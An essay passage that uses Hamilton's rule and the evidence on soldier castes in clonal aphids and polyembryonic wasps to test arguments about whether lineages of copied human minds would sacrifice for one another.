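Nobody has watched lineages of copied minds compete, so Shulman's argument about superorganisms rests on reasoning and assumed growth rates. Animals that clone themselves have competed for millions of years, and in a few species some clones die defending the others. These animals don't make plans as Nora does, but they show how often selection produces self-sacrifice among genetically identical animals, and under what conditions.

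### Hamilton's rule

An animal passes on its genes by having offspring, and also by helping its relatives to have more, because relatives carry many of the same genes. *Conflicts and alliances in insect families* (2001) uses this principle to explain why some insects give up reproducing and help others reproduce instead. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed it as a rule in 1964. Let c be the number of offspring that a helper gives up and b the number that the recipient gains. Let r be their relatedness, which is 0 for two random members of a population and 1 for two members of a clone. A gene that makes animals help will spread when

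rb > c

Full siblings in a species like ours have a relatedness of ½, so selection favors giving up one offspring to help a sibling only if the sibling gains more than two. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so the rule becomes b > c. Nora applies the same inequality to her copies when she weights them equally, except that she measures benefits and costs in welfare rather than offspring.

A conflict like Nora's does occur in animals that reproduce sexually. Suppose one of two full sisters can give up 2 offspring so that the other has 3 more. Their mother is equally related to both, so she gains a grandchild overall, and selection favours genes that make mothers push their daughters into helping. For the helper, the 3 extra offspring count as only ½ × 3 = 1.5, less than the 2 she loses, so selection favours genes that make daughters refuse. Biologists call this parent–offspring conflict, and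 between full siblings it can arise whenever the benefit b is between the cost c and 2c.

In a clone, mother and daughters have the same genes, so this conflict disappears. Nora's copies, if selfish, would each try to benefit a different woman, but the genes that selection acts on are the same throughout the clone. Selection on a clone therefore tends to produce the behaviour Nora would want from her copies, not what selfish copies would choose.

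### Soldiers in galls and caterpillars

Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap, and most species produce several generations of clones between sexual generations. Milius's *Aphids with Attitude* describes *Pemphigus obesinymphae*, a North American species. In spring, a newly hatched female pierces a cottonwood leaf bud, which grows into a hollow chamber, or gall, around her. She gives birth to daughters with thick legs and sharp mouthparts, and they swarm over any insect that gets in. Together they can bring down a predator much heavier than any one of them.

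Soldiers in some species also clean or repair the gall. A crowded gall fills with honeydew, the aphids' sugary waste. In a European species, soldiers coat the drops in wax and roll them out through a hole, and many fall out with them. When Benton and Foster turned some of these galls upside down so that they could not drain, the colonies died. Soldiers of another species repair holes in the gall with their own body fluids. According to Science News Explores' *Young aphids sacrifice themselves to make home repairs*, each soldier can do this only once, and a group can seal a pinhead-sized hole in about 30 minutes.

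In another social species, *Pseudoregma bambucicola*, soldiers use horns on their heads to crush the eggs of a predatory fly. *Functional Morphology and Defensive Behavior in a Social Aphid* reports that a single soldier can lift a newly hatched fly larva and may drop off the plant with it.

How much a soldier gives up varies by species. Some species' soldiers never grow up, while others' later mature and reproduce (INRAE, *Social aphids*). The soldiers of *P. obesinymphae* eventually grow wings and leave. It is harder to tell whether soldiers that can reproduce are sacrificing anything. *Altruistic defence behaviours in aphids* (Wu, Boivin and colleagues, 2010) points out that an animal that fights a predator may also be protecting its own future offspring, or others may be forcing it to fight. A sterile soldier has no future offspring to protect, so her defence can spread her genes only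 through her relatives.

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* also has sterile soldiers. It lays its eggs in moth eggs, and its larvae eat the caterpillar from the inside. According to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, a single wasp egg can produce more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals. Most become ordinary larvae, but some become soldiers, which have large mandibles and attack competitors inside the caterpillar. Uka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual complementarity between host humoral toxicity and soldier caste*, write that female soldiers are more aggressive than males and that their numbers rise when other parasites invade.

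These soldiers also kill their own brothers. When a caterpillar contains a clone of brothers and a clone of sisters, the female soldiers kill most of the males. *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* reports that soldiers exposed to masses of embryos of the opposite sex attacked closely related embryos more often than distantly related ones (p < 0.001). In a second experiment, with only soldiers present, none attacked another soldier, whatever its sex or relatedness. Animals therefore do not always treat closer relatives more gently, at least when those relatives belong to a different clone and may be competitors.

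Biologists have usually explained the killing as a conflict between the sexes. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* argues instead that the dead males' genes benefit too. A few males can fertilize many sisters, and the rest only use up food. For illustration, suppose a caterpillar can feed 1,000 wasps. If 500 are male and all of them survive, their clone can father the offspring of 500 females. If soldiers kill 475 males and the food they would have eaten raises 475 more females, the remaining 25 males can father the offspring of 975. In the study's model, killing about 94 to 98 percent of the males is best for both clones, which agrees quite well with field data.

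This explanation depends on males mating mostly with females from their own caterpillar. Giron (2007) notes that some surviving males leave and mate with unrelated females. If many of the dead males would have done the same, their deaths harmed their clone far more, and the killing looks more like a conflict.

### Why so few aphids have soldiers

Genetic identity is not enough to produce soldiers, since most aphid species have none. *Patrolling and Cleaning* gives the most recent count cited here, about 80 social species out of more than 5,100, or 1.6 percent. All of them belong to two subfamilies, and they are a minority even there. *Clonal mixing in the soldier-producing aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae* (Johnson, Whitfield and colleagues, 2002) gives an earlier count of about 60 out of the 475 species in those subfamilies.

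Because relatedness is the same in every pure clone, the differences between species must come largely from b and c. Aphids in the two subfamilies form galls, which provide both food and shelter and are worth defending. Suppose a predator gets into a gall and would eat 100 aphids, and ten soldiers die killing it. Each death saves ten sisters. On an open leaf, where most aphids can walk away, the same predator might catch only five, so if ten soldiers died killing it, each death would save only half a sister on average.

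The cost also depends on the gall. In *P. obesinymphae*, some galls contain hundreds more young soldiers than can mature there. If a soldier has only a one-in-four chance of growing up, the clone loses a quarter as much when she dies as it would if she were certain to mature. But crowding can reduce the benefit as well, because an aphid who survives a predator may take up room that a sister needed. Pexton and Mayhew point out that competition between relatives can reduce or cancel the advantage of cooperating with them. Hamilton's b therefore has to be the whole clone's gain after subtracting what other members lose. Nora has to make the same subtraction if sending a unit to one copy leaves a third copy worse off.

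A comparison of three European *Pemphigus* species by Foster and Rhoden fits this account. According to Milius, the species that spends the least time in its gall has no soldiers, the one that stays longer has mildly aggressive soldiers, and the one that stays longest has specialized, very aggressive soldiers. Three species are too few to prove that long-lasting galls cause soldiers to evolve, but they show that closely related clonal animals can behave very differently.

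Cloning may make it easier for self-sacrifice to start evolving. *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* estimates that sociality has arisen at least 17 separate times in aphids, compared with once in ants, one to four times in termites, and fewer than 11 times in wasps and bees. But cloning hasn't led to the most elaborate societies. *Temporal division of labor in an aphid social system* describes aphid societies as generally smaller and simpler than those of ants, bees and termites, whose members are usually not clones. The species it studies, *Tuberaphis styraci*, is an exception, with colonies of more than 20,000 aphids and soldiers whose work changes with age.

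This somewhat supports Hanson's doubt that shared values would let a lineage grow without limit, but it is weak evidence about ems, who could use human methods of organization.

### Strangers in the colony

Soldiers may also be rare because a colony can contain more than one clone, so some of the benefit of defending it goes to aphids from other clones. A gall usually opens at some point to let out waste or winged adults, and other aphids can then walk in.

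*Genetic conflict and conditional altruism in social aphid colonies* (Abbot, Withgott and Moran, 2001) examines the mixing of clones in *P. obesinymphae*. Aphids from neighbouring galls look alike, so the researchers used genetic methods to tell the clones apart. According to Johnson and colleagues' summary, an average of 41 percent of the aphids in seven galls were unrelated to their gall's founder. The researchers sampled the galls late in the summer, so the result doesn't show how mixed the colonies were earlier in the year.

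Abbot and colleagues then staged attacks by putting fruit fly larvae into galls. The larvae are harmless, but soldiers attack them as they would a predator. The researchers removed each larva with its attackers attached and checked which clones the attackers came from. If residents and intruders had been equally willing to fight, intruders would have made up about 41 percent of the attackers in a gall with 41 percent intruders. Milius reports that residents made up a disproportionate share. The intruders got the protection of the gall while doing less to defend it, and Johnson and colleagues add that they developed faster, which would let them reproduce sooner.

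The larvae were harmless, so the experiment measured willingness to attack rather than deaths. Seven galls are also a small sample for estimating how common intruders are. Even so, the change in behaviour is striking, because the intruders' species defends its own galls. The same genes can make an aphid fight when she is among her sisters and avoid fighting when she is among strangers.

The intruders may not need to recognize their relatives to behave like this. *Temporal division of labor in an aphid social system* says that social aphids typically lack kin recognition. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* found that relatedness did not affect which aphids an attacker chose, how long a contest lasted or who won. An aphid that has walked to another gall is probably among non-relatives, so a simple rule such as "stop fighting after a journey" would work without any recognition.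 This is a guess, but it would explain how intruders could change their behaviour while residents failed to drive them out.

The residents can't easily confine their help to their own clone, so their sacrifice has to bring a larger benefit. If soldiers protect everyone in the gall equally, and a share m of the others are unrelated to them, the average relatedness is 1 − m. Helping then spreads only if

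(1 − m)b > c

The table applies this to the levels of mixing that the two studies found, assuming that the intruders are unrelated to the residents.

| Colony | Share of strangers | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| One clone only | 0% | more than 1 |
| *P. spyrothecae*, average of 13 galls | 10.4% | more than 1.12 |
| *P. obesinymphae*, average of 7 galls | 41% | more than 1.69 |
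| *P. spyrothecae*, most mixed gall | 59% | more than 2.44 |

Johnson and colleagues estimated how many strangers live in the galls of *P. spyrothecae*, the European species with the longest-lasting galls. They put sticky traps beside 59 galls in Cambridge and found that only 17 percent received any intruders. From the traps, they estimated that strangers made up 0.68 percent of a gall's aphids on average. They then genotyped 277 aphids from 13 other galls and found an average of 10.4 percent. Seven of these galls had no strangers in the sample, while one had 59 percent. The two sets of galls came from different places, and intruders may also breed faster than residents, so the genetic figure could be higher even if few aphids move.

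All the wingless migrants in the traps were young soldiers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that moving to other galls may be part of a soldier's role, perhaps as insurance for the clone in case its own gall fails. On this view, a soldier who leaves home and then refuses to fight is still acting in her clone's interest, because her sisters gain if she survives to breed elsewhere and the only clone harmed is the one whose gall she enters.

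Mixing alone doesn't explain which aphids have soldiers. Two other *Pemphigus* species have up to 25 percent strangers and no known soldiers, while *P. obesinymphae* has 41 percent strangers and has soldiers. Johnson and colleagues also cite a species with no detected mixing and no soldiers. They found no clear trend and concluded that the low level of mixing in *P. spyrothecae* was unlikely to have prevented soldiers from evolving.

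Giron notes that soldiers of the clonal wasp *Copidosoma* can distinguish members of their clone from unrelated wasps. The title of *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* refers to the pea aphid, so some aphids may have this ability too. Nora's changed copies would also need it, or her copy-sibling D could live off them as the intruders live off a gall.

### Genes, goals and choices

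Hamilton's rule and Nora's rule have the same form, but they count different things. Suppose a mutation made every soldier miserable but also a better fighter, so that more of her sisters had offspring. The mutation could spread, though Nora would not want it for her copies. Hamilton's rule also doesn't describe what a soldier wants, if she wants anything. An aphid might attack because of a smell, without concern for her sisters, so her behaviour isn't evidence that competition produces a copy-inclusive goal.

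Nora's copies illustrate the difference. The women in the red and blue rooms share all their genes, so under Hamilton's rule they would help each other whenever b is greater than c, but they refuse because they inherited selfish minds.

The soldiers didn't choose their role, either. *Caste determination in a polyembryonic wasp involves inheritance of germ cells* (Donnell, Corley and colleagues, 2004) reports that the caste of a *Copidosoma* embryo depends on whether it inherits germ cells, the cells from which eggs and sperm develop. No embryo weighs the clone's gain against its own loss, and no ancestor foresees a conflict and acts to prevent it. Their behavior therefore doesn't show whether a selfish agent would be rational to change its goals before a fork.

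Sterility does, however, resemble one of Nora's precautions. A sterile soldier would gain no offspring by refusing to fight, just as a copy whose money is locked away gains nothing by wanting to spend it. The soldiers of *P. obesinymphae* can still grow up and breed, so they can gain by avoiding a fight, and they do avoid fighting in other clones' galls. A lineage might similarly get loyal behaviour by removing the rewards for disloyalty, without changing what its members want.

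The last difference is that aphid clones stay alike for longer than copied minds. Apart from rare mutations, an aphid in September has the same genes as her colony's founder had in April, whereas copied minds drift apart as they learn. Each gall of *P. spyrothecae* also begins with a single founder. If she inherited a tendency not to fight, her clones would share it, and predators could destroy them all. Shulman's lineages would have to return to a saved record to get a similar fresh start.

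Minds can also change much faster than genomes. An aphid clone that would benefit from soldiers can't get them until suitable mutations arise and spread, which may take many generations. Nora's machine could make both her copies care about each other in one night. An outsider who stole a copy and had a similar machine could remove that concern just as quickly, then send her back to the others with the same face and memories as them.
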